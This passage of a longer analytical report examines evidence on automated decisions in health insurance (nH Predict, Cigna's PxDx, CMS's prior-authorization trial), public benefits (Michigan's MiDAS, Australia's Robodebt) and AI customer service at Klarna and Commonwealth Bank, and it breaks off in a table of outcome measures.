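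Overturn rates would help, but the published evidence does not yet include them. Two of the companies, Humata and Cohere, referred questions about their data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. In a June letter published by the Office of Representative Suzan DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked CMS for each state's approval, denial and appeal rates.

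#### Fewer procedures

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the trial's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results for the first six months in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Compared with other states, steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15% in the six trial states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the trial did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

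CMS could present this as a success, since the trial is meant to reduce these procedures. However, the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without. CMS chose services that it believes doctors overuse, so some of the missing procedures were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for patients like Edgerly.

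Delay could explain part of the drop. If procedures that used to take two weeks to arrange now take four to eight, two to six weeks' worth of them will fall outside a 26-week study. That would reduce the count by 8% to 23% even if every patient eventually received treatment. Delay probably explains less than that, because waits may have been shorter outside Washington State and the study's data include patients who aren't in Medicare and didn't need the new approval. If delay was an important cause, the count should partly recover once waiting times stop growing.

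The study also compares states that introduced AI-supported review with states that mostly had no prior authorization for these services. Requiring doctors to ask permission might have reduced the number of procedures by a similar amount even without AI.

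## What inquiries and lawsuits revealed about automated claims decisions

The inspector general's studies showed how often insurers reversed their denials, but not why reviewers had issued them. Lawsuits and legislative inquiries can reveal more about the reasons because courts and lawmakers can demand emails, committee minutes and staff targets. They have obtained such records from several large American health insurers, although the best-known lawsuit is still at least a year from trial. Completed inquiries into two older systems, which made decisions about public benefits in Michigan and Australia, established how many people those systems harmed.

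### How nH Predict enters a decision

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to help manage nursing home stays. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the company, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay and when they can leave. The complaint includes a sample report, described by Medical Xpress (2023), which used scores for mobility, activity and cognition. It carried a note that the patient's health plan had received it "for consideration in authorizing care".

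UnitedHealth Group described the process in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. Care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They use the estimate to plan for the patient's return home, for example by arranging home care, and to help choose when to next check whether Medicare's rules still cover the stay. On that date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records, then either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor. Only the doctor can refuse to pay for more days, and the company says its doctors do this without relying on nH Predict. It also says coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorization in May 2023.

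Even if all of this is true, the program could affect who loses coverage, because it influences how often staff review whether coverage should end. Suppose a patient needs 25 days of care and the program predicts 14. A coordinator who plans around the prediction might review the case three times before day 25. If doctors wrongly ended coverage for 5% of the remaining patients at each review, about 14% of such patients would lose coverage too early. With an accurate prediction, the first review might not come until day 25.

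### What the plaintiffs allege

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for his nursing home care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, although his physical therapist was still noting weakness and limited mobility. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

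The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and punished employees who departed from its predictions. They rely partly on reporting by STAT. According to Healthcare Finance News, STAT found that employees had a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry traces this goal to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. When the suit began, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the case had no merit and that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan.

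For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the goal presumably applied to averages. The goal might do little harm if the predictions were right on average, since long stays would offset short ones. But if patients needed, on average, two more days than predicted, employees could meet the goal only by ending some stays early. Actual stays would then match the predictions, and a manager who compared the two would conclude that the program was extremely accurate.

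#### The 90% error rate

The complaint's most widely repeated claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs infer this from their belief that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. Like naviHealth's 97% overturn rate for prior authorization, that figure would cover only the denials that patients appealed. Measuring how often nH Predict is wrong would instead require comparing its predicted stays with the care that patients turned out to need.

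The complaint also says only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study of individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024, according to KFF.

Several of the plaintiffs' appeals don't fit the 90% figure either. When an insurer stops paying for a nursing home stay, the patient can appeal to an independent reviewer. Glennette Kell won her first appeal, then lost the next two. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost repeatedly. These plaintiffs may be unusual, since people who lose their appeals have larger bills and more reason to sue. The reviewers may also have been wrong. The complaint says Clemens went home after losing her first appeal, fell three days later and was soon in hospital with bleeding in her brain.

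Kell's case shows another problem with counting successful appeals. The insurer had issued a new denial the day before the reviewer reinstated her coverage. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer did this routinely to wear patients down. If so, the overturn rate would count appeals as successes even when the patients were already facing another denial.

### The question before the court

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract, which said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), where each side summarises its case, the plaintiffs say the company forced nurses and doctors to follow nH Predict's output exactly. The company says that doctors made the decisions and that the evidence will prove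 it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, told UnitedHealth to hand over much of what it had tried to withhold. This includes:

- its policies for nursing home claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict;
- documents about the program's design, goals and expected benefits, and about the savings it expected from buying naviHealth;
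- performance and pay records of the coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations;
- the work of its internal AI review board, and records of government investigations into its use of AI on these claims.

Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that UnitedHealth must identify the doctors and coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that doctors, not AI, decide whether care is medically necessary.

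The pay and performance records could be the most revealing. If a coordinator's bonus depended on matching the predictions, the company's claim that she was free to ignore them would be less convincing. The records from before 2019 could show whether employees' targets changed when the company started using the program.

The court refused to order disclosure of the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, which it did not consider relevant to the contract claims. Without these, outside experts will find it hard to test the predictions. The trial might therefore establish who made the decisions but not how many were wrong. The plaintiffs' theory of damages doesn't require that number. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the kind of review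 they had been promised.

In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group again called the central allegation false and asked to add a defence based on the government's approval of its rates. No one had yet given a deposition about the facts. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

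### What Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is about more than nH Predict. It concerns post-acute care, which patients receive in nursing homes, rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals after leaving an ordinary hospital. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members.

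UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, it was automating parts of its reviews. In early 2021 it tested a model that was recorded in committee minutes as producing "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the additional denials were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. A month later, the committee tentatively approved the model.

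The company may have been right about the additional denials. Software might read a long medical file more carefully than a tired nurse and find good reasons to refuse care as well as to approve it. But the model could also have increased denials by misreading the files. To tell the difference, the company would need doctors to judge a sample of the cases without knowing what the model had recommended.

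In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. The company could use such predictions to correct weak denials before they harmed anyone. It could also correct only the weak denials that patients were likely to appeal, which would lower the overturn rate while patients less likely to appeal went without care. The report documents the discussion but doesn't establish that the company used predictions in either way.

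#### Did nH Predict cause the increase?

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, the year naviHealth began managing this care for the company. In a July letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) gives the 2022 rate as 12.6%, which implies a 2019 rate of about 1.4%. The timing makes naviHealth a plausible cause, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as a program, so the timing doesn't show how much the program contributed.

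The letter also gives a rate of 12.9% for June 2024. The senators present this as evidence that the problem had persisted or worsened, though a difference of 0.3 points between a full year and a single month means little. The lack of a decline is more interesting, because the company says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization a year earlier. If that is true and the requests were similar, the program probably wasn't needed to keep denials high. Employees may have kept applying standards they learned while using it, or there may have been another cause.

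UnitedHealthcare also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for that kind of care, and the plaintiffs gave the court no evidence that it does. Other software may have contributed, but nH Predict probably had little to do with much of the company's unusually strict treatment of post-acute care.

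#### Savings at CVS and training at Humana

CVS's documents describe its financial aims most clearly. In a 2019 presentation, the company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million the previous year by denying requests for inpatient facilities, mostly by refusing admissions. It later tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought should be denied. In April 2021, CVS introduced an AI system to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

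CVS also considered requiring prior authorization for fewer requests, but "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings were "too large to move forward", according to a March 2022 presentation. This resembles the excessive cost cutting in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model. CVS's figures show that managers treated approvals as a cost, but they don't establish that patients needed the refused care.

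CVS's denials of post-acute care rose by roughly 12% per member, even though its denial rate stayed fairly stable, because it subjected more requests per member to prior authorization. The number of these requests rose by 57.5%, while membership grew by about 40%.

Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, seemingly for a different reason. The increase followed training sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The investigators couldn't tell how much Humana used automation to deny requests. The company had also relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic, so part of the increase may have been a return to normal.

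#### The companies' replies

UnitedHealthcare said the Senate report mischaracterised its practices and ignored Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. All three companies told the subcommittee that only people could issue final denials. The investigators replied that employees might feel pressure to accept whatever the software recommended. In a July 2026 letter, they asked UnitedHealthcare for its policies on preventing this and for the number of patients who received another notice ending their coverage after winning an appeal.

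On November 12, 2026, UnitedHealth published its own review of how UnitedHealthcare writes the medical criteria for its coverage decisions. According to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026), the review found only minor faults but did not examine how employees apply the criteria to the more than 48 million people in the company's plans. Sound criteria matter because a reviewer who follows a bad rule perfectly will still make bad decisions. But the review did not address the dispute over nH Predict, which is about whether staff followed the criteria or the program.

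### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Requiring a doctor to make the final decision may do little to protect patients if the doctor doesn't read the file. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the system sends the claim to a company doctor, who can sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

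Internal documents also showed that when Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to PxDx, it estimated that it would deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. It expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that doesn't use AI. It said the system speeds up payment to doctors by approving most of the claims it checks. It also said PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. That does distinguish it from nH Predict, which can affect whether a patient stays in a nursing home, but a patient may still have to pay for a test they have already had. Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over the system in September 2026.

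To show that its doctors exercise judgement, a company could publish how long they spend on each file and how often they reject the software's recommendation. An average of 1.2 seconds per file is strong evidence that nobody considered the patient's medical history, though neither figure would prove that the decisions were right.

### Michigan's fraud cases

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system that compared what people reported when they claimed benefits with what their employers reported. Employers often reported earnings for a whole quarter, and MiDAS could spread these evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden earnings in March.

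When the system found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, or gave an answer the system classed as evidence of intent, it automatically recorded fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

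The agency's income from penalties and interest rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. False accusations raised both this income and the number of fraud cases the system found. Because of the penalty, a mistaken claim that someone owed $1,000 could bring in $5,000. An official who judged the system by either figure would have thought it was working extremely well.

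Lawyers for the accused noticed that innocent clients were arriving with nearly identical cases. Workers and a union sued in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped letting the system decide alone. In late 2016 the agency disclosed that 93% of the 22,427 automated fraud findings it had reviewed were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings.

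Findings with human involvement were wrong far less often, although employees may have handled different kinds of cases. But 44% of them were still wrong, which is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, so having a person involved at some stage was not an adequate safeguard. The fully automated findings continued for nearly two years, and the agency took more than three years to disclose how many were wrong. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, nine years after the system began.

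### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its scheme popularly known as Robodebt, piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Their entitlement depended on their earnings in each two-week period, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

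Suppose a student earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 per two-week period. The student correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they had A$1,000 of unreported income in each of those periods. Unless the student could supply old payslips or bank records, the government could treat the average as fact and issue a debt.

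The government had forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing after explaining the discrepancy. Ministers took this as a sign that the checks worked, but they had no comparable count of people who owed nothing and paid anyway because they couldn't find their payslips.

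Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of an administrative tribunal, ruled against the practice. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method. It didn't concede that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. That was nearly five years after the lawyers' warning and more than three years after the scheme expanded.

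A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and reported that it had cost about A$565 million more than it had saved. That figure doesn't account for the distress of the people who received the demands. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

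### Lessons that still apply

Both public systems applied simple rules, and some of their faults would be less likely in a modern AI system. A language model could be used to check a payslip for signs that someone had worked for only part of the year and to draft a sensible question about it. But lawyers could reproduce the Robodebt calculation with a pocket calculator and show a court why it was wrong. This would be much harder with a model such as nH Predict, especially if a court denied them access to the source code.

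Michigan's system treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, much as some sellers of support bots count a customer's silence as satisfaction. In both cases, the organisation's metrics improve when it fails to reach someone. A more capable model would have the same problem if its operators kept interpreting silence this way.

The choice of success measure matters as much. Money recovered and fraud cases found both rose whether accusations were true or false, just as an insurer's savings rise whether or not its refusals of care are justified. Neither government routinely checked a random sample of accusations against complete records before demanding money. A few hundred such checks in the first month would probably have exposed an error rate as high as Michigan's.

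Documents from lawsuits and inquiries are good evidence of what particular managers knew and wanted, but they don't reliably show how common such conduct is. Lawyers and lawmakers pursue organisations that people have complained about, then quote the most damaging pages. Internal documents from an insurer whose software quickly approves valid claims are unlikely to be published. The denial rates reported by the Senate are more representative because the three insurers it examined covered so much of the market, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. To estimate how often automated decisions fail people, investigators would have to check a random sample of decisions from many organisations, including those that nobody has sued.

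## What companies and customers report

Courts and lawmakers seldom demand a company's customer support records, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company announces and what its customers tell pollsters. Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for its buy-now-pay-later service, has announced more than most, and both supporters and critics of AI customer service cite it.

### Klarna's first month

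In February 2024 Klarna published results from the first month of an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's support chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as customers who dealt with people. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million.

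Satisfaction and repeat inquiries are better evidence of how customers fared than a containment rate, so Klarna's list was more informative than many sellers' advertising. The time saved is harder to interpret. In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast from Sequoia Capital, an investor in both Klarna and OpenAI, Siemiatkowski said that human agents often had several chats open at once, so customers waited between replies. He put the old average at 14 minutes.

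Klarna's figures fit this explanation. If 700 agents would have handled 2.3 million chats in a month, each would have handled about 3,300. At 11 minutes per chat, that is about 600 hours, nearly four times a full-time month. Each agent must therefore have had almost four chats open at a time and worked on each for only about three minutes. The bot spared customers a lot of waiting, but the figures don't show whether its answers were better.

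The bot may not be the only reason repeat inquiries fell, either. Siemiatkowski said Klarna had to write clearer manuals for the bot, and that these also helped its human agents. Klarna also started from a low base. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, quotes him as admitting that it was "not necessarily the best company in the world" at phone menus and FAQs. A company whose website already answers simple questions well would have fewer of them left for a bot.

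Klarna's support costs were already falling before it launched its bot in 2024. Fintech Takes gives its customer service and operations costs as $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. They fell by $47 million in the year before the launch and by $37 million in 2024. Klarna was growing, so its costs might have risen in 2024 without the bot, but the company was clearly saving money in other ways too. According to the trade news site CX Dive, Klarna also reported that its service cost per transaction fell by 40%, to $0.19, in the two years to early 2025. The bot was running for only about half of that time.

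### "Lower quality"

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) presented this as a reversal, as did coverage in many other outlets.

It isn't clear which part of the service he meant, and he gave no figure for the decline. In the same interview he called investment in human support "the way of the future for us". March reports that he soon afterwards criticised the outsourced agents Klarna had relied on, who had limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates. Part of the problem may have been cheap human support, which Klarna had used long before it had a bot.

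Klarna denied that it was retreating from AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left. According to CX Dive, the new hiring had begun with a pilot of two freelance agents, though Siemiatkowski hoped that such workers would eventually replace Klarna's thousands of outsourced workers. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the headlines were wrong. He said the bot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people, and could now answer harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service.

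Between Klarna's two announcements, the monthly total fell from 2.3 million conversations to 1.3 million errands, while the number of jobs Klarna said the bot replaced rose from 700 to 800. That works out to about 3,300 conversations per job in 2024 and about 1,600 errands per job in 2025. The bot may have taken on longer cases, or one errand may include several conversations. Without Klarna's formula, an outsider can't tell whether the bot's work grew.

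Other figures hadn't changed. In May 2025 Klarna still said the bot handled two-thirds of chats, reduced repeat inquiries by 25% and cut resolution times from 11 minutes to two. Its spokesperson also told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82%, which is the same drop from 11 minutes to two. Klarna seems to have been repeating its first-month results from February 2024, which can't show what happened to quality later.

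Some later accounts also describe the 25% drop in repeat inquiries that Klarna reported as an increase. Cobalt Intelligence's *Klarna's failed AI experiment in Customer Service* (2025), for example, states that Klarna reported 25% more repeat inquiries because of bot failures.

### Which number could have shown the decline?

In *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, Fisher (2025) noticed that "lower quality" seemed to contradict the company's steady satisfaction scores. He suggested that the scores might have slipped since, or that the damage was in something Klarna hadn't published. A third possibility is that the scores were accurate but compared different kinds of chats.

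The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that about 3,000 outsourced agents had handled customer service. The bot took two-thirds of the chats but replaced only 700 of those agents, or 23%. The gap is wide, though the two shares aren't strictly comparable because the agents also answered phones and settled disputes between shoppers and shops. The bot probably took most of the easy chats.

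Suppose that before a company introduced a bot, customers rated staff 4.5 out of 5 on simple questions and 3.9 on complex ones. If two-thirds of questions were simple, the average was 4.3. The bot then takes over the simple questions and customers rate it 4.2, while staff keep the complex ones and still get 3.9. The bot's score is close to the old average and higher than the staff's current score, but satisfaction among customers with simple questions has fallen from 4.5 to 4.2.

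Of the measures Klarna announced, the repeat-inquiry rate would have been the most likely to reveal a decline in service, if the company had updated it and reported it separately for each type of problem. It might still have missed the decline, because on Taobao repeat contacts barely changed while ratings of the AI's chats fell sharply.

Klarna collects a better measure. Its *Annual Report 2025* says the company surveys customers after phone calls and chats with first-line support, asking whether their issue was resolved and how satisfied they were. If Klarna published the resolution results separately for the bot and staff, and for simple and complex problems, outsiders could test its claims much more easily. But the report's section on consumers says the company has not yet set "time-bound and outcome-oriented targets", and the metrics listed there cover privacy, information security and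 marketing.

Klarna's figures for the third quarter of 2025, reported by CX Dive, are again favourable. The company said that its bot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but the number of active users grew by 32%, so the quarterly cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents.

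Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had cut costs too far. She also wondered whether the savings were partly a matter of presentation, since Klarna went public that September. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried Klarna's bot in 2024, found it "underwhelming" but harmless. It recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person.

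Klarna has kept adding to its AI services. In November 2026 it gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

### Who answers the survey

Klarna's claim of equal satisfaction also depends on which customers filled in the survey. If satisfied customers answer more often than dissatisfied ones, the average rating overstates quality, a problem known as nonresponse bias.

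Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company. Staff satisfy 600, who would rate the service 5, and fail the other 400, who would rate it 2. The true average is 3.8. But 30% of the satisfied customers answer the survey and only 10% of the others do, so the company receives 180 fives and 40 twos and reports an average of 4.45.

The company then introduces a bot that satisfies only 500 of the 1,000 customers. The table shows two ways the survey could turn out.

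| | Staff | Bot, same response rates | Bot, fewer unhappy customers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Unsatisfied customers | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Replies from satisfied customers | 180 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Replies from unsatisfied customers | 40 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 25 (5%) |
| True average rating | 3.80 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Reported average rating | 4.45 | 4.25 | 4.57 |

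If response rates stay the same, the reported rating is too high both times, but it still falls, so a manager would notice that something was wrong. If more unhappy customers close the window before the survey appears, the rating rises while the service gets worse. The only warning might then be the drop in the overall response rate from 22% to 17.5%.

Surveys can also make a service look worse than it is if angry customers are the most eager to answer. A company can't assume the two errors cancel out. It can compare response rates for the bot and for staff, as Wang and colleagues did on Taobao, but equal rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may be answering in each group.

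### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. An AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line was to replace 45 of them, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

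In the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, by contrast, members say that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts and apologised to the staff. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

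Both accounts of the calls could be true. If customers made 5,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have 3,000 more to answer. A decision about jobs depends on how many calls are left for staff, which can't be worked out from the deflection figure (the number of calls the bot took) alone.

The bank's claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week also looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about 44 calls per worker per week. If each call took ten minutes including notes, 2,000 calls would take 333 hours, or about nine people's working weeks. Even if breaks, training and time between calls doubled that to 18 people, it would be far short of 45. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or to shorten the calls it passed on.

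None of this shows that callers got worse answers. The bank told Cyber Daily that the technology made help "easier and faster" to get (*CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025). The extra calls could have come from people the bot hadn't helped, or they could have had an unrelated cause, such as a new product. To find out, the bank would have had to record why people called and how many had already spoken to the bot.

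### Reports of success

Companies that report success with AI often report speed. In October 2026 the cosmetics company L'Oréal said that AI tools had cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64%. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about ten minutes and 15 screens, and now the adviser types a request. Customers probably benefit from the shorter wait, and the task carries little risk of a wrong answer. In more complicated cases, a 64% cut could mean either that advisers spend less time clicking through screens or that they take less care with the customer's problem.

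Klarna comes closest to reporting lasting success with outcome data. It claimed equal satisfaction at launch and 21 months later, and fewer repeat inquiries in both 2024 and 2025. The two claims about repeat inquiries apparently rest on the same measurement. Vagaro's steady 92% satisfaction score is similar evidence from a smaller company. Neither company has published the response rates or the comparison of similar cases that would make its claims convincing.

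Surveys of managers don't fill this gap. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. The survey covered all kinds of AI projects, and it was about returns to the company rather than results for customers.

### What customers tell pollsters

The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers, including both consumers and business buyers, in February and March 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, reports four of the results:

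- 49% said they would have been open to using a company chatbot, had there been one.
- 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service.
- 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.
- 87% said access to a human agent was essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service.

Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, attributes the gap between 49% and 7% to customers' bad experiences with earlier bots. That is probably part of the reason, but the first question was about what people would have done "if the company had provided one", so some of them presumably had no bot to use. The share of customers who avoid a bot when the company offers one would be a better measure of reluctance. At Klarna in 2024, roughly 30% avoided it, and Siemiatkowski said the most common reason was that they began by typing "Agent".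 He thought many of them didn't especially want a person but had learned to distrust chatbots.

The 87% is a strong result, but it concerns whether a person should be available, not how often customers would ask for one. Someone happy to let a bot track a parcel may still want a person if the parcel disappears. The 27% reflects how people predicted they would behave, and they might act differently if the bot answered at once and the phone queue took an hour.

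#### Polls paid for by vendors

*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 US adults paid for by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. More than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests. Yet 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

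These results can help Parloa, because a seller of new AI agents benefits if customers hate the old bots and would welcome better ones. The 85% question also described a system that works, so respondents had little reason to refuse it. The question didn't include a choice between that system and a person who also solved nine problems out of ten.

The poll's ranking of complaints is also weak. "Talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" came first, at 25.9%, ahead of long hold times at 22.8%. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error on that 3.1-point difference would be about 4.3 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

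CX Dive cites two more vendor surveys. In one by Verint, more than two-thirds of customers had had a bad chatbot experience, most often because the bot couldn't answer their question. That need not mean that most chats go badly. If one chat in ten did, and people had each used a chatbot ten times, about 65% of them would have had at least one bad experience:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

In the other survey, by Five9, 86% said empathy and human connection mattered more than a quick response. Comparing only empathy and speed leaves out the reason most people contact a company, which is to have a problem solved.

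Fisher reports a larger survey of more than 7,000 customers by Accenture, a consulting firm that also has services to sell. Only 18% felt technology had improved their customer service experience. The question covered every kind of technology, and the other 82% could include many people who noticed no change.

#### Preference and results

In these polls, many people say they distrust service bots and want a way to reach a person, and the vendors' results are consistent with Gartner's. This can help a company decide where to offer a transfer to staff. But opinions about bots in general can't establish whether a particular bot solved fewer problems than the staff it replaced, since customers may dislike a correct answer from a bot or like a friendly person who gives a wrong one.

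Reports from individual companies have a different weakness, because outsiders hear mainly about unusual cases. Klarna drew attention because it boasted, and Commonwealth Bank because a union challenged it, so the number of such stories doesn't show how often automation fails. The bank's admission is still strong evidence about the bank, since making it was against the bank's interest. Siemiatkowski's remark was also against Klarna's interest, but he gave no number and didn't clearly say which service had declined, so the remark doesn't establish whether the bot caused the decline.

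## Outcome measures for each service

Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's claims would have been much easier to judge if the companies had published how many of the people who contacted them got their problems solved. In many organisations, nobody is responsible for that number. Deloitte, a consulting firm that surveyed 30 US banking executives and 100 bank customers in 2026, reports that banks often judge their contact centres by satisfaction scores, call length, cost per contact and deflection. The fraud, disputes and digital teams each have their own targets, and no manager is responsible for whether the customer's problem gets solved.

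Deloitte advises banks to track measures including repeat contacts, complaints, cost per resolved issue and customer retention. These are better choices, but they have gaps. Cost per resolved issue can fall because customers give up, and retention isn't a useful measure at a tax office, because its customers can't leave.

### Customer service

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolution rate | People whose problem the customer or the records confirm as solved ÷ everyone who asked for help | Many customers never reply |
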